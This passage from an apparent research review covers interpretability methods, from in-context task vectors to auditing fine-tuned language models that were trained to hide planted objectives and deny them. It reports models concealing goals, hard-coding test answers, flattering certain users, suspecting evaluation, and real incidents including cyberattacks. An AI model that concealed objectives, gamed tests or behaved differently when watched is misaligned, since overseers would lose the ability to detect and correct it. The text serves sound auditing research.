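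Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 networks trained on S₅, which averaged 100% accuracy. Using the unified explanation, they proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half of the networks, they could prove nothing with it. Many of these networks differed from the explanation, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Using the coset explanation, they could not prove accuracy above 0% for any network.

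A result of 0% is not strong evidence that an explanation is false, because the proof may use needlessly pessimistic estimates. Wu and colleagues regard the coset account as a partial explanation. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm, and found effects in the same direction. Passing these interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have counted against it.

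### When do two explanations conflict?

Whether the clock and the pizza conflict depends on how detailed an explanation is meant to be. McCracken and colleagues compare their general algorithm to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. At that level, the clock and the pizza agree, since both use several frequencies to narrow down the answer. But they are incompatible descriptions of what reaches the MLP. For 3 + 9 modulo 12 at the lowest frequency, the clock predicts a point on the edge of the circle and the pizza predicts its centre, so at most one can be right about a given network.

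Networks can also use the same algorithm but spread the computation differently across their neurons. Sager and colleagues changed how training distributes updates across neurons in networks that add modulo 31. The effective number of participating neurons rose from about 154 to 254 out of 256, but the networks still used the same kind of wave-based calculation. Someone comparing lists of important neurons would find a large difference between these networks even though they share an algorithm.

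The choice of mathematical tool can also make one algorithm look like two. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to need nearly every frequency, which suggested a more complicated method than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to measuring frequencies with the numbers in their usual order, which suits addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two numbers adds their exponents: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Arranging the numbers by exponent leaves only a few frequencies, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents on a circle.

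## Can a rule inferred from examples in a prompt be read from the hidden state?

In the modular-addition networks, training had fixed the rule in the weights. A language model can also infer a rule from a few input–output examples in its prompt and apply it to a new input without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it answers "Yellow", although the prompt contains no instruction to name a colour.

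Because the weights stay the same, anything the model has learned from the examples must be in its activations. But no single activation has to contain the rule. For each new input, the model could attend to the examples and copy the answer from the most similar one.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model works in two stages. Its early layers compress the examples S into a vector θ(S), and its later layers apply that vector to the new input x:

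output = f(x; θ(S)).

To test this, they had to keep x out of θ and stop the later layers from looking back at the examples. Their procedure is a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on the examples followed by a dummy input, such as "Plum →", and save the activation at the last arrow after some layer L. This is the task vector.
2. Run the model on "Corn →" with no examples, but replace the activation at the arrow after layer L with the task vector.
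3. Check whether the model answers "Yellow".

Across 18 tasks, such as translating words and naming capitals, seven models kept about 80–90% of their accuracy when a task vector replaced the examples. With neither examples nor a task vector, they kept only 10–20%. The task vector worked best at a layer in the middle of the network. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses this comparison as a definition, saying that a task vector has formed if the model does about as well with it as with the examples, and better than with neither.

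Hendel and colleagues also left examples of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector for another. When the examples changed present-tense verbs to the past tense, LLaMA produced the past tense 96% of the time without patching. With the vector for the "-ing" form patched in, it produced that form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it performed the patched task 77% and 78% of the time. The model therefore relied mainly on the vector, even when the prompt contained examples of a different rule.

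### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built their vectors from attention heads. They first averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which demonstrate no rule, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The heads that did most to restore the correct answer across tasks form a small set A, with 10 of the 448 heads in the model GPT-J. The function vector for task t is the sum of their average outputs:

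v(t) = Σ (average output of head a on task t), over all heads a in A.

A function vector is added to an activation rather than replacing it, as a task vector does. Across six tasks, with no examples in the prompt, adding the function vector raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures count only inputs that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. Adding the layer's whole average activation reached 9.5% in GPT-J, so the choice of attention heads used to build the function vector mattered.

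Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'The word "daily" means', GPT-J normally continued with "every day", but with the English–French vector it continued with "tous les jours".

### The rule or a list of likely answers?

These experiments show that one vector can make a model follow a rule, but not that the vector contains the rule. Suppose a model has learned only two tasks, XOR and OR. One bit can select between them while the weights store both truth tables. Someone who read that bit would know which task the model was doing but could not work out the task's truth table from the bit alone. Todd and colleagues describe function vectors similarly, as triggers for a procedure that the model carries out.

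A vector could contain even less than a task's identity, such as a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues passed function vectors through GPT-J's output layer, the vector for capital cities gave names of capitals, but the English–French vector gave nonsense. They then built new vectors that matched the originals only on their top 100 words. Accuracy fell from 83.2% to 58.1% for capital cities and from 70.5% to 5.7% for capitalising a word. Likely answers therefore account for much of the capital-cities vector's effect but very little of the capitalisation vector's.

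Some function vectors can also be added and subtracted to make a vector for a new task, which would be surprising if they were arbitrary labels. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the vector for naming the capital of the first country and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. With the resulting vector, GPT-J correctly named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when prompted with ten examples. The same method failed for other tasks, reaching only 7% accuracy for the antonym of the last word.

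In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared steering with decoding for 12 tasks in six models. Nadaf steered with the average difference between activations with and without examples, and decoded with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering gave an accuracy above 10%, but the logit lens had the correct answer among its top ten words at most 10% of the time at every layer. A nonlinear probe found the answer in five of these cases, and no decoder found it in the other five.

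The logit lens test used runs without the vector and checked for the answer rather than the rule. The result shows that a vector can produce an answer that was not readable beforehand, but it is weaker evidence about whether the rule itself is readable.

### Memories of the examples

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, it could easily carry traces of those examples' answers. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), Adler, Byers and Crovella looked for such traces using a variant of the function vector. They took the selected heads' average output on a task and subtracted the heads' expected output at the same token in ordinary text.

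With the vector for capitals, the small model GPT-2 answered all 120 test questions with the name of a capital, but only one answer was correct. To see why, the researchers decoded the vectors into ranked lists of words. They recorded the median rank of the answers in the examples and, separately, of other correct answers kept for testing. A lower number means the vector favours the word more.

| Model and task | Answers in the examples | Answers kept for testing |
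|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, capitals | 9 | 37 |
| GPT-2, past tense | 44 | 265 |
| Gemma-2, capitals | 23 | 52 |
| Gemma-2, past tense | 3,028 | 1,550 |

Capitals in neither group had a median rank of 34 in GPT-2, while unrelated words ranked around 21,000. GPT-2's vector therefore represents capitals in general, with a small preference for the seen ones that was enough to put one of them first.

Adler and colleagues conclude that Gemma-2's vectors do not favour answers from the examples. The past-tense ranks support this, but the ranks for capitals are in the same order as GPT-2's, and each group contained only ten words. The model's answers are better evidence. With one choice of heads, Gemma-2 named the right capital for 91% of the test countries, which it could not have done by repeating capitals from the examples.

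### Task identity without the rule's details

Experiments on small transformers can separate a task's identity from its content, because researchers know every task in the training data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, used Markov chains with ten states. Each chain has a table giving the probability of each possible next state from each current state. The transformer receives a sequence from one chain and predicts the next state.

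When the training data came from fewer than about 94 chains, the transformers memorised the tables. One part of the network encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector λ, and the second attention layer averages these vectors:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(previous state, current state).

The last MLP combines φ with the current state to make the prediction. When Gibson and colleagues replaced φ with its value from another chain's sequence, the transformer used the other chain's table.

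During training, the information in φ about which chain produced the sequence rose towards its maximum of log₂ 64 = 6 bits for 64 chains. Linear decoding showed that φ represents the probability of each known chain, not the frequencies of pairs in the sequence. Each table's 90 free probabilities are in the weights, so φ only has to select a table, like the bit that selects XOR or OR.

Transformers trained on more chains developed a different circuit, at least at first. This circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed them, so it also works on chains that were not in the training data. At each step it needs only the row of the table for the current state. No single activation therefore has to contain the complete rule, even though the transformer has inferred the rule from the prompt in a stronger sense than the memorising transformer has.

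### Mixtures of familiar tasks

A short prompt may not be enough to identify the task. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied what the activation contains in that case. In one experiment, they trained small transformers on sequences of rolls, each from one of a fixed set of biased dice. After t rolls, the activation was approximately

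h(t) = μ(t) + Σ βₖθₖ + ν(latest roll).

Here μ(t) is the average activation at that position, θₖ is the task vector for die k, and ν depends only on the latest roll. The weights βₖ are never negative and add up to one. They approximate the probability of each die given the rolls so far, as calculated by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a die is equally likely to be fair or loaded so that it rolls a six half the time. After one six, the probability that it is loaded is ½ / (½ + ⅙) = 75%, so the activation should contain 0.75 of the loaded die's task vector and 0.25 of the fair die's. After two sixes, the weights should be 0.9 and 0.1. A readout that gives only the most likely task would lose this uncertainty.

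All mixtures of two task vectors lie on a line. But a new die can differ from the familiar ones in five independent ways, because it has six probabilities that add up to one. Yan and colleagues prove that a model cannot predict all such dice accurately while keeping its activations close to the line, provided its predictions change smoothly with the activation. More generally, some activation must be at least this far from the space of familiar tasks:

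(c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d/k) − 1).

The familiar task vectors span k dimensions, and the correct predictions vary in d dimensions. The largest prediction error is δ, L is an upper limit on how quickly predictions change with the activation, and c and C are constants. The bound is informative only when d is much larger than k.

The theorem shows that activations for a new task must fall outside the space of familiar task vectors, but not in which direction. In the experiments, these activations used directions nearly orthogonal to the familiar task vectors, but only after training on sufficiently diverse tasks. A researcher who described every activation as a mixture of known task vectors would miss the part that distinguishes a new rule from familiar ones.

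### Examples that amplify an existing circuit

Familiar words make it hard to tell whether a model has inferred a rule or recognised a task from its training data. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used patterns of arbitrary words instead. The third word repeats the first in an ABA pattern, such as "lamp, river, lamp", and the second in an ABB pattern. The model sees some complete patterns and then has to finish a new one.

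Earlier research had found a circuit of three groups of attention heads for this task. Abstraction heads represent words by their place in the pattern, induction heads predict which place comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the word from that place. Wessel found that this circuit was already active after one example, when Gemma 2 2B completed only 17% of ABA patterns correctly. With more examples, mostly the same heads mattered, but their individual effects grew up to eightfold.

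Wessel then patched the heads' outputs from a prompt with ten examples into prompts with one example or none. The table shows accuracy on ABA patterns. Accuracy was 99% with ten examples and no patching.

| What was patched | No examples | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 17% |
| Retrieval heads only | 18% | 67% |
| All available groups | 56% | 88% |

A prompt with no examples has no completed pattern for the abstraction heads to work on, so Wessel could patch only the other two groups. The model still completed the same pattern with its first or second word, depending on which rule the ten examples had followed. The later stages of the circuit could therefore work before the model had seen any examples.

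Some of the improvement may come from transferring the answer itself, since the two prompts shared words and patching only the retrieval heads reached 67%. To control for this, a test on the induction heads used ten examples with entirely different words. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching these heads gave 83% accuracy on ABA patterns whether or not the words matched. With different words, the improvement was about two-thirds as large in Gemma and about half as large in Qwen 3 4B. The induction heads in Gemma and Qwen therefore seem to carry some information about particular words as well as the rule.

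A function vector raised Gemma's accuracy on prompts without examples from 1% to 86%. When Wessel switched off the retrieval heads, accuracy fell to 13%, so the vector works only if later heads can carry out the rule. This fits the idea that examples provide the input to an existing circuit. But the experiment included only two rules, and one bit is enough to choose between them, so it does not show whether the vector contains the relation "the third word equals the first" or just selects that rule.

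### Rules that no single vector holds

A model may also form a usable task vector at only a few points in the prompt. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 3 models on prompts that mark each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:". Activations from the colon just before an answer usually worked as task vectors, meaning that they made the model perform the task when inserted into another run. Activations from the other formatting tokens almost never worked, even though linear probes could identify the task from nearly all of them.

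Two of the 14 simple tasks involved counting colours or fruits in a list. The models improved on these with more examples, but even vectors taken at the last colon of prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which one vector may not capture. Yan and colleagues found a clearer limit when they hid a string of balanced brackets among random tokens. The next bracket can depend on all the earlier ones, and the activations no longer separated into a task vector and a part for the latest token.

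When a prompt asked for several different operations in a row, patching in the vector from the colon usually restored only the first. Vectors for later operations formed at the commas before their answers, but patching these vectors alone did not fully restore those operations. Li and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over several positions. Their main tests patch one token at one layer, so they could miss a rule that can be recovered only from a combination of activations.

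Function and task vectors can fail to transfer a rule that a model has inferred from examples. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". With these vectors, GPT-J identified the negating word, "not", with about 90% accuracy, and Qwen with about 80%. Accuracy in identifying the words that "not" applies to ranged from 0% to 50%, even though the test included only sentences that each model had answered correctly when given ten examples.

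## Can a rule planted by fine-tuning be read from a language model?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller set of examples. It can put a rule into the weights, so that the model follows it without seeing any examples in the prompt, and it can also teach the model to deny having the rule. Researchers use such models to test methods for reading rules from activations. They plant a rule, give an investigator access to the model's activations, and compare the investigator's answer with the planted rule. Many of these studies use questioning the model as a baseline, because reading activations is worth the effort only if it finds more than questioning does.

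### Auditing games and secret words

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested this with an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version of this model trained from Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The invented study lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal doing so.

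The rule is to do whatever reward models supposedly overrate, and an investigator has to identify that rule to win. An investigator who notices chocolate in every recipe has found only one of its effects.

Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose training data left out the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the first autoencoder worked as an elaborate way to search for incriminating documents.

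Cywiński and colleagues built models with smaller secrets, which are easier to score. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe three kinds:

- Taboo models give hints about a secret word but never write it. There are 20 of them, each with its own word.
- User-gender models answer as if the user has a particular gender, but deny knowing it.
- Side-constraint models follow an extra instruction that the prompt contains in encoded form, and never mention it.

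The side-constraint secret is in the prompt, while the other two are in the weights. Identifying one word out of 20 takes only 4.3 bits of information, so a readout can identify a Taboo model's word without showing how the model chooses its hints.

The best way to get these secrets without looking inside the models was to have each model complete the user's next message from an opening such as "The secret is". Training had taught the models not to reveal the secret in their own replies, and this method doesn't ask for a reply.

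### Subtracting the original model

If the original model is available, a researcher can run both models on the same texts and subtract their average activations:

δ = average of h(tuned) − average of h(original).

Taking the difference δ between the two models' activations cancels out whatever they have in common. Minder and colleagues (2025) used this in the activation difference lens, which inserts δ into a prompt and records how the model continues. They also added a multiple of δ to the model's activations, large enough to make the generated text almost incoherent, to see what the text was about. An AI agent then guesses the purpose of the fine-tuning from these outputs. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, such an agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

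In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) applied the logit lens to δ for Taboo models and checked where the secret word ranked among all words. The secret word ranked high when the models were giving hints. When the prompts were about something else, or the models had learned to refuse questions about the secret, some ranks were close to those from shuffled labels.

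Tests of differencing can also be unrealistically easy. If every fine-tuning example concerns the same subject, the model may carry traces of that subject into unrelated text, where they are easy to find. Researchers now often mix in ordinary conversations to weaken these traces. Karvonen and colleagues used ordinary chat for half of the data when fine-tuning models to give bad advice about finance, extreme sports or medicine. The activation difference lens then scored about 2 out of 5, slightly better than prompting. A score of 2 means identifying the subject of the fine-tuning, and a higher score requires identifying that something is wrong with the model. However, most of these models behaved normally outside their subject, so a higher score may not have been possible.

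Another problem is that a readout may identify the model instead of its secret. Linear probes in Bersia and Gaintseva's study identified the secret word almost perfectly, even on unrelated prompts. But the training and test data both included activations from the same fine-tuned models, so a probe could succeed by learning which model an activation came from.

Differencing also works on single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model, and report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

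### Comparing a model with a reference panel

An auditor may not have the original model, or may suspect that it has the same problem. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare the suspect model with a panel of four models from other developers:

1. Run the panel on a large collection of text and train one sparse autoencoder on all four models' activations. This gives a shared code z(x) for each piece of text x, using up to 65,536 features.
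2. Keep that code fixed and fit a linear map D that predicts the suspect model's activation h(x) from z(x).
3. Train a second sparse autoencoder on the residual, r(x) = h(x) − D z(x).

The code z(x) comes from the panel's activations on the same text. The residual is therefore the part of the suspect model's activation that the panel's features do not predict.

Wu and Che tested the method on versions of Mistral and Qwen with planted objectives about a fictional dessert brand, Ptolemaic epicycles and the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, three for each model, the planted objective ranked first among the features from the residual. Intervening on the residual features stopped the planted behaviour for every combination of model and objective. On Mistral, Wu and Che compared the method with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and with a crosscoder, which learns shared features for two models,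 and neither ranked the planted objective first.

The planted topics are unusual, which may have made them easier to find among the other differences between the models. The models differ in many other ways, since the shared code left unexplained 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's.

In Qwen, the residual also contained features for emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. Steering with these features changed how Qwen framed political questions. Nobody had planted this tendency, so there was no specified rule to check it against. Wu and Che treat the result as a finding about Qwen relative to that panel and those prompts. A panel of different models might not have produced the same features.

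### Asking a second model about the activation

The methods so far produce words or features that someone still has to interpret. An Activation Oracle answers questions about activations directly. It is a copy of the original model with a small set of additional weights, and its prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each activation. At an early layer, the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder becomes

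h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖,

where v is the activation to interpret. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), then h′ = (3, 9). Using v = (0, 200) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its length. A tiny difference between two models therefore has as much influence as a large one.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

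- questions about the instructions in a conversation's system prompt;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive;
- predictions of up to 20 tokens before or after the text that produced the activations.

The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, not the fine-tuned ones, so an oracle that names a Taboo model's secret word cannot have learned the word from that model's training data.

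The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On the side-constraint task, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It also beat the earlier interpretability methods on user gender, but it matched or beat the best prompting method on only two of the three tasks. On the bad-advice models, it scored about the same as the activation difference lens.

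An oracle might succeed by reconstructing the text behind an activation and guessing the answer from it. To test whether it can do more, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave them prompts such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to use the activations to answer questions such as what her favourite food was. With open models, it was right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained oracle. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time.

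The oracle therefore recovered something that was not in the text, but asking the fine-tuned models directly gave the right answer more than 80% of the time. The models' accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers rephrased the questions to require a yes or no, so the facts may not have been clearly present in the activations that the oracle received.

### Poor calibration and blind spots

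An oracle usually answers even when it has found nothing. The first section's study of safety-relevant tasks found that many answers only paraphrased nearby text. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, report that about half of the free-text answers in that study were too generic to check.

Torrielli and colleagues tested whether confidence scores could identify the correct answers. They gave four oracles the secret-word task, on which accuracy ranged from 17% to 65%. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 did not help. When the secret word was "blue", one oracle rated both a correct and an incorrect answer 100.

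A better method was to ask the same question 20 times and measure how often the most common answer came back:

confidence = (number of samples with the most common answer) / 20.

In the "blue" example, this gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

The most accurate method was to list the 20 possible words and have the oracle score each one, which more than doubled accuracy in the best case. When the oracle writes freely, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the right answer. But scoring a list can only check for rules that are already on it, and an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list.

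Accuracy also depends on the layer. With Qwen3.6-27B, it was 41% for activations taken three-quarters of the way through the model but only 6% for those taken halfway through. An auditor who tried only the middle layer might have concluded that the model had no secret.

Bersia and Gaintseva found that training the oracle on activations from the suspect model itself can backfire. They compared three kinds of oracle on models fine-tuned only to give hints about a secret word.

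| Activations used to train the oracle | Exact word recovered | Word or a close associate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The third kind of oracle was worst at finding the one word that had been present throughout its training. Linear probes could still read the word inside the oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but not its answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was in the background of every training example but was hardly ever the correct answer. The differences were smaller for models that refuse to discuss the secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read.

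Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrongly and were not trained to express uncertainty. They also say the oracles may not be the best choice for many practical problems. For example, oracles could detect when a model was making things up, but simple prompting also did this well.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. A natural language autoencoder does not need such answers. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

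1. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation of its own, R(z).
3. Training adjusts both models to minimise the average error, L = E‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

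FVE = 1 − L / (variance of h),

which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it makes no error.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers produced garbled text while the FVE went up. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts that produced the activations. This gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to 0.6–0.8. A penalty also kept the verbaliser from moving too far from its starting point.

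The two models could still have developed a private code. The researchers checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

But even an FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained. Distortion here is error in the activation, so a description can omit a planted rule while adding little distortion if the rule changes the activation only slightly.

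### The auditing game without training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that exploits reward-model biases, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. They trained the natural language autoencoder on generic text, without the synthetic documents about the invented study. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the investigator found the model's underlying objective in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools.

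In a typical successful run, the investigator got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text produced features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them. The natural language autoencoder mainly helped the investigator connect the biases and did not significantly increase the number of biases the investigator found.

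This result also depended on the layer. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

The descriptions may have drawn on the verbaliser's weights as well as the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the fine-tuned model, so it had already learned the invented Oxford study and might have recalled it after a slight hint from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their training draws out the model's latent knowledge. That is enough for an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it is weaker evidence that a particular activation contained the rule. Giving the same verbaliser activations from the original model would help distinguish the two possibilities.

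Natural language autoencoders have also helped to trace a rule that fine-tuning planted by accident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before the prompt contained any obvious clue. Researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the data. This case is a more realistic test than most auditing games because nobody designed the rule to be found.

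### Invented details

Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text did not name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared many such claims with the original texts. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims were more reliable when they recurred at several nearby tokens.

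The reconstructor helps somewhat in identifying false claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to judge individual claims. False claims were about as common late in training as early on, so the descriptions did not become more truthful as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) improved.

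All of these checks concern claims about the text. A description's claim that a model is hiding an objective can't be checked against the text. The verbaliser might infer the objective from the context it can recover, even if the activation does not represent it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this could happen, but speculate that the verbaliser is less able to make such inferences than the model itself would be if asked a follow-up question, because the verbaliser receives only one activation instead of the whole context. Unlike an oracle, it also receives no question that could suggest an answer. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming any conclusion with another method.

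Editing a description is one way to test it. In one experiment, the prompt asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt indicated a reward for even numbers. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector, although the edit did not say to produce odd numbers. This suggests the description captured something the model was using. However, the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

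### Do better readouts lead to better audits?

The auditing game uses one model with one hidden objective, so a tool might do well on it by luck. AuditBench contains 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

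The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or synthetic documents that describe it. To make the models less likely to confess when questioned, they collected prompts that drew out confessions and rewrote the replies to reveal nothing. They trained some models on the rewritten replies and conversations that show the behaviour, and others on the same kinds of material with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions.

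The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The table shows some of the success rates, averaged across all the models.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
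| Raw text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generated user messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Replies with a fixed beginning, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. The five that do are Activation Oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. They helped most with models trained on synthetic documents but not with KTO, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference with models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points with KTO-trained models.

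Looking inside a model sometimes helped the agent find a planted behaviour much more often. One model was trained on synthetic documents to be sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the user discussed specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting with the model, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an Activation Oracle. But it found the behaviour in 15 audits with two of the tools that used a helper model.

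None of the five internal tools helped to detect models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Generated user messages revealed this behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one such model, because the users in those messages claimed to work at Anthropic. The oracle, the autoencoder and the logit lens all read activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts triggered the rule, its effect may have been absent from the activations.

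Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce useful evidence without improving the audit, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Among the reasons they give is that agents often ignored their tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agents. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to problems they did not have, which the agents then wasted time investigating.

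Agents also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model wrote code that passed tests by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder showed relevant features, for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agents then asked generic coding questions. A tool's score on its own can therefore overstate how much the tool will help an audit.

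These results suggest that the auditing game was a fairly easy test for natural language autoencoders, which AuditBench did not test. The model in the game had learned about its biases partly from synthetic documents, and models trained on such documents were the easiest to audit in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that even their hardest models may be easier to audit than one whose objective arose gradually during ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of the activations. Nobody knows which kind of planted rule best resembles one that a future model might acquire on its own.

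### What laboratories use these readouts for

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. One question was whether a model suspected it was being tested, since it might then behave better than usual. On a set of software problems, descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations showed signs of this suspicion in 26% of cases, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Because nobody can directly observe what the model suspects, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the method by rewriting the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on each test.

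In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. The team now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not mention in its output, and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it does write may reveal less. Another is a series of real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, after which investigators wanted to know why the model had made its decisions.

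A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical safety problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic has also continued to develop new readouts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced one that identifies concepts a model is ready to put into words, and applied it to auditing.

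The computation that natural language autoencoders need still limits where laboratories can use them. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. They expect that laboratories might instead monitor a model throughout training with linear probes and sparse autoencoders, which need far less computation.
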